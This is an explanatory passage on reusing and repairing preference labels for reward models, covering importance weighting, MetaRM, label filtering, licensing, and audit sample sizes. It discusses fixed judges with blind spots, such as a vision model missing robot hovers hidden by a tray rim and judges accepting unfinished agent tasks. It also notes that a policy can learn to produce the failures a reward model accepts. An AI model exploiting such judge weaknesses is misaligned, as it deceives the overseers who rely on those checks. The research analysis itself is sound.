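The simulated annotator in the four-round study had fixed preferences, but real people's preferences may change. For drifting preferences, *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a method that reduces each label's weight exponentially with age, and reports that a standard way of training on preference pairs degrades without it. The two results are compatible because old labels are worth keeping while only the policy changes, but become misleading once people's preferences change.

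### Giving old labels new weights

If a developer can't afford new labels, the old ones can be weighted so that they represent the new policy better. Statisticians call this *importance weighting*. For a preference pair, the weight is

w = [new(chosen) × new(rejected)] / [old(chosen) × old(rejected)],

where new(·) and old(·) are the probabilities that the new and old policies would write that response to the prompt. The reward model then trains on w × loss instead of the plain loss. The probability that people prefer one response to the other would appear both above and below the line, so it cancels. It cancels only because the question is the same.

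In the earlier example, the share of long answers rises from 10% to 70% and accuracy falls from 87% to 69%. Suppose the developer has 1,000 labels, 900 on pairs of short answers and 100 on pairs of long ones, and wants the short pairs to count for 30% of the total and the long pairs for 70%. Each short pair gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3 and each long pair a weight of 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. The short pairs then count for 300 in total and the long ones for 700.

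The correction makes the result noisier, because 100 labels now do the work of 700. A common rule of thumb expresses this as an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted labels that would give an equally precise average:

(Σw)² / Σw² = (900 × 1/3 + 100 × 7)² / (900 × 1/9 + 100 × 49) = 1,000² / 5,000 = 200

The developer still has 1,000 labels, but they give only as much precision as 200 would. If four of the 100 long pairs are mislabeled, those four now count as much as 84 short pairs.

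Ackermann and colleagues prove a guarantee that shows the same trade-off. With N labels, the weighted reward model's loss on the new policy's responses exceeds the best achievable loss by at most

W × [4 × complexity + C × √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)].

Here W is the largest weight, C is the largest possible loss on one pair, δ is the chance that the guarantee fails, and the complexity term measures how easily the reward model can fit noise. Both terms in the brackets typically shrink in proportion to 1/√N, so a largest weight of 7 would require about 49 times as many labels for an equally strong guarantee. That is the worst case. By the rule of thumb, the example would need only five times as many.

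Real weights are far more extreme, because the probability of a response is a product over all its tokens. If every token in two 100-token responses is 10% more likely under the new policy than under the old one, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. A few pairs with such large weights would dominate training. The researchers therefore raised each weight to the power 0.001, which turns 190 million into 1.02, so the weights in their language experiments were nearly equal.

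The researchers retrained the reward model on the reweighted labels after every 100,000 training samples, and penalised the model being trained for straying from the latest policy instead of the original one. On a summarisation task, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary training on the same labels. A larger reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. When GPT-4.1 nano did both instead, the method raised the win rate from 57.0% to 70.4%.

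How much of this came from the weights is less clear. The researchers tested the parts of the method in single runs:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| With the moved penalty only | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

About two-thirds of the gain appeared without any change to the reward model. Making the weights less equal also had no consistent effect. Powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%. Retraining the reward model with exactly equal weights would be a useful control.

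The clearest demonstration of weighting is a toy problem in which the policy picks a point on a square. The researchers used the weights at full strength, with a reward model too small to represent the true reward exactly. Ordinary training soon stalled, while three stages of training with reweighted labels came close to the best possible policy. The original policy had scattered its choices over the whole square, so there were old labels near any point the policy later picked.

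### Responses the old policy never gave

An archive of a chatbot's answers rarely has such complete coverage. Suppose the new chatbot puts a tenth of its answers in tables and none of the 1,000 old pairs contains one. The weight for a table would be 0.1 / 0, and there would be no label to apply it to. The reward model can't learn whether people like tables from the other labels, however they are weighted. If one old pair did contain tables, its weight would be about 100, and that one label would count as much as about 300 labels on short answers.

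In theory, language models avoid this problem because they give every possible response a probability above zero, an assumption Ackermann and colleagues rely on in their proof. But a response that the old policy would write once in a billion attempts almost certainly won't appear in even a million pairs. The weights could eventually correct for its absence only if the supply of labels were unlimited, which is not true of any real archive.

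The method also requires the old policy's probability for every response in the archive. A developer who saved the old model can compute these probabilities, but nobody can compute them for most of the labeled responses that developers reuse. Forum members' answers have no such probability, and public datasets often mix responses from models that are no longer available.

### Adapting to new responses without labels

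Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, avoid that requirement. Their method, MetaRM, uses new responses but asks nobody to judge them. They had noticed that after reinforcement learning, a reward model gave nearly the same score to different responses to a prompt, as if it could no longer tell them apart. (Part of this may be accurate. Reinforcement learning also made the responses less varied, so some may have deserved similar scores.)

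MetaRM tries to spread the scores out again. The latest policy writes several responses to each prompt, and the method computes

J = average of sigmoid(|r(response i) − r(response j)|)

over pairs of those responses, up to a constant factor. J is larger when the scores are further apart. Each training step then has three parts. The method nudges a temporary copy of the reward model in the direction that raises J. It computes the ordinary loss on old preference pairs with that copy, and works out which change would reduce it. Finally, it applies that change to the original reward model. By the researchers' analysis, old pairs have more influence when learning from them also helps to separate the new responses.

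Like importance weighting, MetaRM changes how much influence old labels have. It favours pairs that help the reward model learn distinctions that also separate the new responses, whereas importance weighting favours pairs that the new policy would be likely to generate.

J uses the absolute difference between two responses' scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same J as scores of 1 and 2. J therefore provides no information about which new response is better, and the reward model has to learn that from the old labels. If it learned from those labels to prefer padding, MetaRM could widen the gap between its scores for more and less padded new responses.

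Judging by the policies it produced, the method did more good than harm. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in several rounds on the same old labels, and asked people to compare its responses to 100 prompts with those of the starting model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the trained model won:

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
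| 1 | 48% | 44% | 54% |
| 2 | 63% | 65% | 57% |
| 3 | 72% | 69% | 63% |
| 4 | 68% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | – | – | 69% |

The best round also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the same labels. For helpfulness, people preferred it in 67% of comparisons and the ordinary model in 5%. The researchers seem to have chosen the best round by its results on this kind of test, which would somewhat exaggerate its lead.

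With 100 prompts, a fall of four points could be chance, but the win rate fell after its peak on all three tasks, and GPT-4's ratings of the same models fell too. Dou and colleagues conclude that the method has an upper limit. A limit would be expected if each round extracts more from the same old labels while the policy moves further from them.

The adapted reward model wasn't tested on new responses that people had labelled. Its accuracy on old pairs hardly changed, and its scores for new responses were more spread out, but neither result shows that it ranked the new responses correctly. The policies' win rates are indirect evidence that it often did. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) goes further by using the reward model's own scores to divide new responses into good and bad examples, then retraining the reward model on them. The method leaves out ambiguous cases but could still reinforce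 the reward model's confident mistakes.

### A better policy with failures that are harder to see

A fixed judge can miss a growing share of failures even if the policy never trains on its scores. Guan, Zhang and colleagues showed this in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (October 2026), using a simulated robot arm that had to put a small cube in a tray. The arm followed a script with adjustable settings, such as how low to bring the cube and whether to let go of it. After each round of 100 attempts, the researchers fitted the settings to the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. A vision-language model judged from the final image of each attempt whether the robot had succeeded, but its answers had no effect on training.

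One kind of failure was a "hover", in which the arm still held the cube above the floor of the tray. These are averages over 20 runs:

| | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Hovers, as a share of attempts | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Undetected hovers, as a share of attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Undetected hovers, as a share of hovers | 31.1% | 50.0% |

The last two rows show the same mistakes as a share of different totals. In 10,000 attempts without training, the arm hovered 1,592 times and the judge accepted 497 of those hovers as successes. With training, it hovered 175 times and the judge accepted 86. Undetected failures per attempt, which matter most to someone relying on the robot, fell by more than four-fifths. But the judge is now less useful for finding the remaining failures or training the robot further, because it misses about half of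 them.

The cause was the rim of the tray, which stood 2 centimetres above the tray's floor. The camera was low and in front, so the rim could hide the gap under the cube when the arm held the cube below the top of the rim. When the arm held it higher, the gap was easy to see. In a separate test with 40 scenes, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

Training raised the share of hovers below the rim from 31% to 53%. The judge's own behaviour hardly changed. It accepted 86% of the low hovers and 6% of the high ones without training, and 90% and 5% with it. The new mixture accounts for almost the whole increase:

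without training: 0.31 × 86% + 0.69 × 6% ≈ 31%

with training: 0.53 × 90% + 0.47 × 5% ≈ 50%

The arm hovered lower because the script used the same height setting whether or not it let go. Successful attempts tended to release the cube low down, so fitting the settings to them lowered the remaining hovers too. A neural network might not link the two heights. When the researchers fitted the settings to all attempts, including failures, the judge missed 41.4% of hovers, so more than half of the increase came from the fitting procedure rather than from learning to succeed. The result comes from only one judge, one task and one camera position.

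Advance testing missed the judge's weakness because the original test images showed hovers only above the rim. The judge rejected every one, so the researchers classed this combination of judge, task and camera as having no blind spot. A second camera would have helped only if it was placed well. With a camera pointing straight down, the judge accepted none of the 160 low hovers, but with one at an oblique angle it accepted all of them.

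The judge in this experiment was Qwen3.8-27B, a general vision-language model that nobody had trained on reused labels for the task, so the result applies to reuse only by analogy. A success model trained on an old policy's attempts also stays fixed while the policy improves, and its labels may contain as few low hovers as those test images did. SuccessVQA's steady accuracy on new agents doesn't rule out the same problem, because an average over all attempts can hide a change in one kind of failure.

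Researchers could detect such a change by labeling the new policy's own failures, but collecting those failures takes more attempts as the policy improves. To see 100 hovers, they would need about 630 attempts without training and about 5,700 with it.

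## The cost of reusing, repairing and replacing labels

A developer who already has labels can train on them as they are, repair them or collect new ones. With reused labels, someone else has already paid for the judging, but the developer still has to convert and clean the labels, make sure that the law and the licence allow the new use, and check the finished model on deployment data. That check can easily be the most expensive of these steps, and it is still necessary if the developer collects new training labels.

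### Converting and cleaning

Converting existing labels mostly takes programming. Du and colleagues turned half a million rated recordings into training examples with a few rules about votes and frames. Cleaning labels is harder because the developer has to decide which ones to trust.

One way to find unreliable labels is to compare several people's judgments of the same item. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators compared each pair of chatbot answers on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other. The developers kept the three most similar judgments of each pair. They discarded the 10% of pairs on which those three were far apart and the 22% on which the judgments averaged out to no preference. A reward model trained on the rest scored 93.7% on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7% when the developers left in the pairs with wide disagreement, and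 to 92.3% when they also used every judgment instead of the three most similar.

Many archives contain only one judgment per item, so this filter won't work on them. Asking more people is expensive. To estimate the share p of people who prefer an answer to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a developer needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

judgments. If 80% of people prefer one answer, a margin of 10 points takes 62 judgments of that single pair. An evenly divided pair takes 97.

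Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) cite these figures in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* as a reason to filter pairs with a model instead. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset and dropped the pairs whose two answers it scored almost equally. To test whether these were the doubtful pairs, they had GPT-4 compare 512 pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the largest score differences, GPT-4 made the same choice all 12 times on over half the pairs, and 83% of those choices matched the human label. Among the fifth with the smallest differences, GPT-4's choices split 9 to 3 or more evenly on nearly 40% of pairs, and its majority choice matched the human label less than half the time.

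Policies trained with the filtered data did better in GPT-4's comparisons, so the filter seems to help. But it uses only the size of the score difference, not which answer scored higher. It therefore keeps pairs that the reward model confidently ranks against the human label, although those labels may well be wrong. It also removes close comparisons, which a reward model may have to make once its policy writes mostly good answers.

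### Permission

StackExchange publishes its users' contributions under Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licences, which allow commercial use. Anyone who shares the material must credit its authors, and anyone who shares an adapted version must use the same licence or a compatible one. It is unsettled whether a reward model trained on the answers counts as an adapted version. Reddit's terms for its data interface are stricter, and grant no right to train models on users' posts without the rights holders' permission. *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which was released for training reward models, has a Creative Commons licence that requires only credit.

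Labels can also be personal data, for instance when a company stores a thumbs-up with the user's account and conversation. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes, and Article 5 forbids later processing that is incompatible with them. If an organisation has neither consent nor a specific law to rely on for a new purpose, Article 6 requires it to consider factors including the link between the old and new purposes, the setting in which it collected the data, the data's sensitivity, the possible consequences for the people concerned, and safeguards such as encryption. Scientific research counts as a compatible purpose if suitable safeguards are in place.

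A company that collected thumbs-ups to monitor its service therefore can't assume it is allowed to train a reward model on them. The regulation wouldn't apply if the data were truly anonymous, but chat logs are hard to anonymise because people write about themselves. If a developer removes the link between a rater's judgments, it can no longer look for raters who click at random.

### Three repairs

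A developer can keep the old prompts and answers and replace some or all of the judgments. *HelpSteer2-Preference* compares direct human preferences with preferences derived from ratings. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to relabel part of Anthropic's dataset. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to label two datasets, then uses human labels to correct the labels most likely to be wrong.

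| Repair | New human work | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HelpSteer2-Preference*: human comparisons in place of converted ratings | All pairs | RewardBench | 92.9% | 93.7% |
| Li and colleagues: machine labels in place of human ones | None | RewardBench, safety part | 91.2% | 93.7% |
| Xu and colleagues: corrected machine labels, Anthropic's dataset | 6% of pairs | Match with human labels | 74.7% | 89.6% |
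| Xu and colleagues: corrected machine labels, summaries | 7% of pairs | Match with human labels | 78.8% | 88.0% |

The measures and starting points differ, so the sizes of the gains say little about which method is best.

### Comparing answers that people had already rated

The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* rated two answers and then compared them in the same session. The developers released the comparisons after the ratings but had collected both together, so the comparisons were not strictly a repair. The data still show what a developer loses by converting ratings into comparisons, because the same people judged the same answers both ways.

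In 45.5% of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them. Converting the ratings into comparisons cannot recover that preference, but the loss hardly affected the reward model. A model trained on the ratings scored 93.0%. Further training on pairs converted from the ratings left it at 92.9%, and further training on the human comparisons raised it to 93.7%. Training on comparisons alone did no better than training on ratings alone, so a developer who has only ratings can train the model to predict them without converting them.

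The effect on a policy was larger. The developers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model directly on each set of pairs, without a reward model. Before this training, the model scored 55.7 on Arena Hard and 38.1 on AlpacaEval. Training on converted ratings lowered these scores to 47.7 and 32.6. Training on human comparisons raised the AlpacaEval score to 40.4 but probably did slight harm on Arena Hard, where the model scored 52.8.

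### Relabelling by machine

Li and colleagues began with 100 safety rules written by GPT-4. For each pair of answers, a small model picked the five rules that were most relevant and on which the answers were likely to differ most. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then rated both answers on those rules, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one. The researchers trained one reward model on 5,000 pairs with these labels and another on 5,000 pairs with the original human labels.

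The new machine labels helped only with requests that a chatbot should refuse. On 136 such requests, the model trained on machine labels preferred the refusal 90.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the model trained on human labels. On 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the machine-label model did worse, scoring 89.6% against 94.0%, or about 26 mistakes instead of 15.

The relabeling seems to have changed what the labels measure more than it corrected errors. In the harmlessness part of Anthropic's dataset, the preferred reply is only the less harmful of the two, and often neither is a refusal. The machine rated each reply against safety rules, which is closer to what the benchmark tests. The researchers apparently started from an existing reward model that had scored 92.7% on the safety part, so training on 5,000 of the original labels lowered its score and training on 5,000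 of the new ones raised it. A developer whose users complain about needless refusals might still prefer the human labels.

### Correcting the likeliest mistakes

Xu and colleagues wanted to spend human effort only where a machine was likely to be wrong. GPT-4o first labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. For each pair, they then computed

d = r(answer labelled better) − r(answer labelled worse).

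A large positive d means the label fits the pattern the reward model has learned. A value near or below zero means the pair has no clear pattern or contradicts the others. The method automatically flips the labels with the most negative values and asks people to label the pairs with values just above those. The next reward model trains on the machine labels with high values and on the human labels, each repeated several times so that the machine labels don't outweigh them. The researchers repeated this for up to five rounds on a quarter of the data.

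Most of the gain came from choosing the pairs well. Labeling the same number of randomly chosen pairs improved accuracy about a sixteenth as much on Anthropic's dataset and about a fifth as much on the summaries. The method also needed human answers. In a separate test on Anthropic's dataset, five rounds without them raised accuracy only from 75.0% to 75.7%, while the full method reached 87.7%.

The final reward models then relabelled each full dataset, and the researchers trained policies on the new labels. On Anthropic's dataset, with a language model as judge, the new policy beat the starting model in 58.1% of comparisons, against 55.7% for a policy trained on all the human labels and 49.2% for one trained on GPT-4o's labels. Xu and colleagues think their policy did better because the method had removed noise from the human labels.

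The human answers seem to have come from the labels already in each dataset, so "accuracy" here means agreement with those labels. Li and colleagues got better results on a safety benchmark by replacing those same labels in Anthropic's dataset. Both results can be right, because agreement with the existing labels and performance on a safety benchmark are different measures of success.

People could use the same ranking to recheck pairs in an archive of old human labels that contradict the rest. Like the filter for careless users, it would miss a mistake that runs through the whole archive, because the few labels that contradict it would look like the errors. Xu and colleagues guard against this by asking the user about a sample of the high-value pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. For reused labels, that sample may matter more than correcting individual labels.

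People can judge only a tiny share of the pairs in very large datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduces a collection of 40 million preference pairs, 26 million of them curated by people and by language-model judges that follow human guidance. At one minute per pair, one person would need about 433,000 hours to judge 26 million, so the language models must have done nearly all of the judging. A reward model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on this collection beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model on average over seven benchmarks. The collection also gave better results than any existing mixture of preference data that the developers compared it with. Careful selection can evidently make up for a large difference in model size, although newer base models may account for some of the lead.

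### The hours behind a new label

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) recorded in *OSReward* how much work a carefully verified label takes. They wanted to test how well vision-language models judge agents that operate computers and phones. They chose not to reuse recordings and labels from existing benchmarks, because many of those labels came from scripts that make mistakes and some of the tasks are too ambiguous for a definite verdict.

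Annotators wrote about 1,500 tasks, of which roughly 800 passed a colleague's review. Agents from four model families attempted these tasks, and three annotators independently judged each of 1,128 recordings. They looked at every screenshot, read the agent's reasoning and wrote down their own. All three agreed on 75% of the recordings, and two senior reviewers discussed each of the others and settled on a verdict. The team discarded 109 recordings with quality problems, which left 1,019.

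The judging took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes for each recording kept, not including writing the tasks or running the agents. The 3,384 readings averaged at most about 14 minutes each, so most of the time comes from having three people rather than one read every recording, and from resolving their disagreements.

Asking annotators a simpler question can make labels much faster to collect. *ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied recordings of a two-armed robot folding towels, a task with eight stages. Annotators completed 100 samples in an eight-hour shift when they marked where each stage began and ended, and 250 when they only had to say whether the robot was making progress, losing progress or doing neither.

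The simpler labels also recorded moments when the robot undid its own work, which the stage boundaries left out. Mao and colleagues trained a reward model on these labels and used its scores to decide how much a policy should learn from each part of a demonstration. The policy folded towels successfully in 92.3% of attempts, compared with 78.5% when the scores came from an earlier reward model based on stage boundaries. The two reward models also differed in design, so the labels may not account for all of the improvement.

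A developer may not need many new labels if the model has already learned most of the task from old ones. COMET got over 60% of the benefit of 6,000 biomedical judgments from the first 1,000. A reward model trained on forum votes needed only 7,000 further labels to recognise correct answers better than a model trained on 100,000 labels but no votes.

### Training labels from agreeing judges

Sun and colleagues also wanted to train a reward model, which required far more than 1,019 recordings. They used language models instead of people as judges and kept a recording only if several strong judges agreed almost unanimously. About 85% of the recordings passed, and the 70,000 that remained yielded 96,600 training examples. At 47 minutes per recording, verified human labels for those 70,000 would have taken about 55,000 hours. Nearly half of the judges' verdicts were on recordings that other projects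 had released, so the researchers reused existing recordings on a large scale but replaced their labels.

Fine-tuning a 9-billion-parameter model on these examples, then training it with reinforcement learning, raised its balanced accuracy on the human-labelled recordings from 79.4% to 86.3%. The original model correctly classified 99% of successes but only 60% of failures, while the trained model correctly classified about 86% of each. The best general model in the comparison reached a balanced accuracy of 90.2%.

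The small model's main advantage is its price. A modest run of reinforcement learning requires about 51,200 verdicts, which would cost roughly $68 with the small model and $2,300 with GPT-5.5, at prices from the spring of 2026. People would need about 12,000 hours to produce as many verdicts, at 14 minutes per reading.

Requiring judges to agree removes only the errors they don't share. The 27 judges that Sun and colleagues tested accepted failures about three times as often as they rejected successes. Most often they accepted an unfinished task as complete, apparently because they relied more on the agent's written account than on the screenshots. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone. Some failures can therefore pass even a unanimous vote and enter the training data labeled as successes.

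The filter also drops cases on which the judges disagree, which may be the ones a reward model most needs to learn. On 284 hard recordings, most of which the human annotators had also disagreed on, the trained model's balanced accuracy was 61.9% and the best judge's was only 69.7%. Human effort would be most useful on recordings like these.

### Checking the model on deployment data

Only fresh human judgments of deployment data can show whether a model works in deployment, whatever labels it was trained on. A small test set is not enough. The reward model that Mao and colleagues trained correctly classified all 12 successes and all 12 failures in one check, but a model that recognised only 78% of failures would still classify all 12 failures correctly about one time in 20.

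Suppose a developer expects a success model to be about 80% accurate and wants to measure this to within 5 points, separately for successes and failures. The formula for the number of judgments applies here too:

n = 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 246

The developer needs 492 recordings, 246 of successes and 246 of failures. That would take about 386 hours at Sun and colleagues' rate, or two shifts if labeling were as quick as it was for Mao and colleagues.

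This assumes that the developer already has 246 failures. If the deployed agent fails 5% of the time, finding that many in a random sample would take about 246 / 0.05 = 4,920 recordings. Verifying them would take about 3,860 hours, nearly all spent confirming successes. Estimating only the balanced accuracy to within 5 points would take half as many recordings, because the errors in the two figures partly cancel out. But the separate figure for failures matters most for a reward, since a policy can learn to produce the failures that the model accepts.

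Having people check only the recordings that the model marks as failures saves time, but it makes the model look far better at detecting failures than it is. Suppose 500 of 10,000 recordings are failures, and the model correctly marks 300 of them but also wrongly marks 475 successes as failures. People check the 775 marked recordings and find 300 real failures, all of which the model had marked, so its accuracy on failures appears to be 100%. It is actually 60%, because the model missed another 200 failures among the 9,225 recordings that nobody checked. Most of the judges in *OSReward* err by accepting failures, so this shortcut would hide their most common mistake.

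A better plan is to check random samples of both the marked and the accepted recordings, then scale each result up to the size of its group. In the example, a sample of 1,000 accepted recordings would contain about 22 missed failures, which suggests about 200 in all. That sample is large enough to reveal the problem but not to measure it precisely, since the number of missed failures in it could easily range from 13 to 31 by chance. Checking those 1,000 recordings would still take about 785 hours.

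Using one reader instead of three would cut the cost, but it would also distort the result. Any two annotators in *OSReward* agreed on 83% of recordings before the review, which is about what we would see if each made independent mistakes on 9%. If a model is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the reader's, the two will agree on

0.8 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.09 ≈ 75%

of recordings. The audit would understate the model's accuracy by about 5 points, as much as the whole margin of error that the 492 recordings were meant to achieve. A developer could have one person read every recording and call in two more only when that person disagrees with the model, but this would leave in place any mistakes that the reader and the model share.
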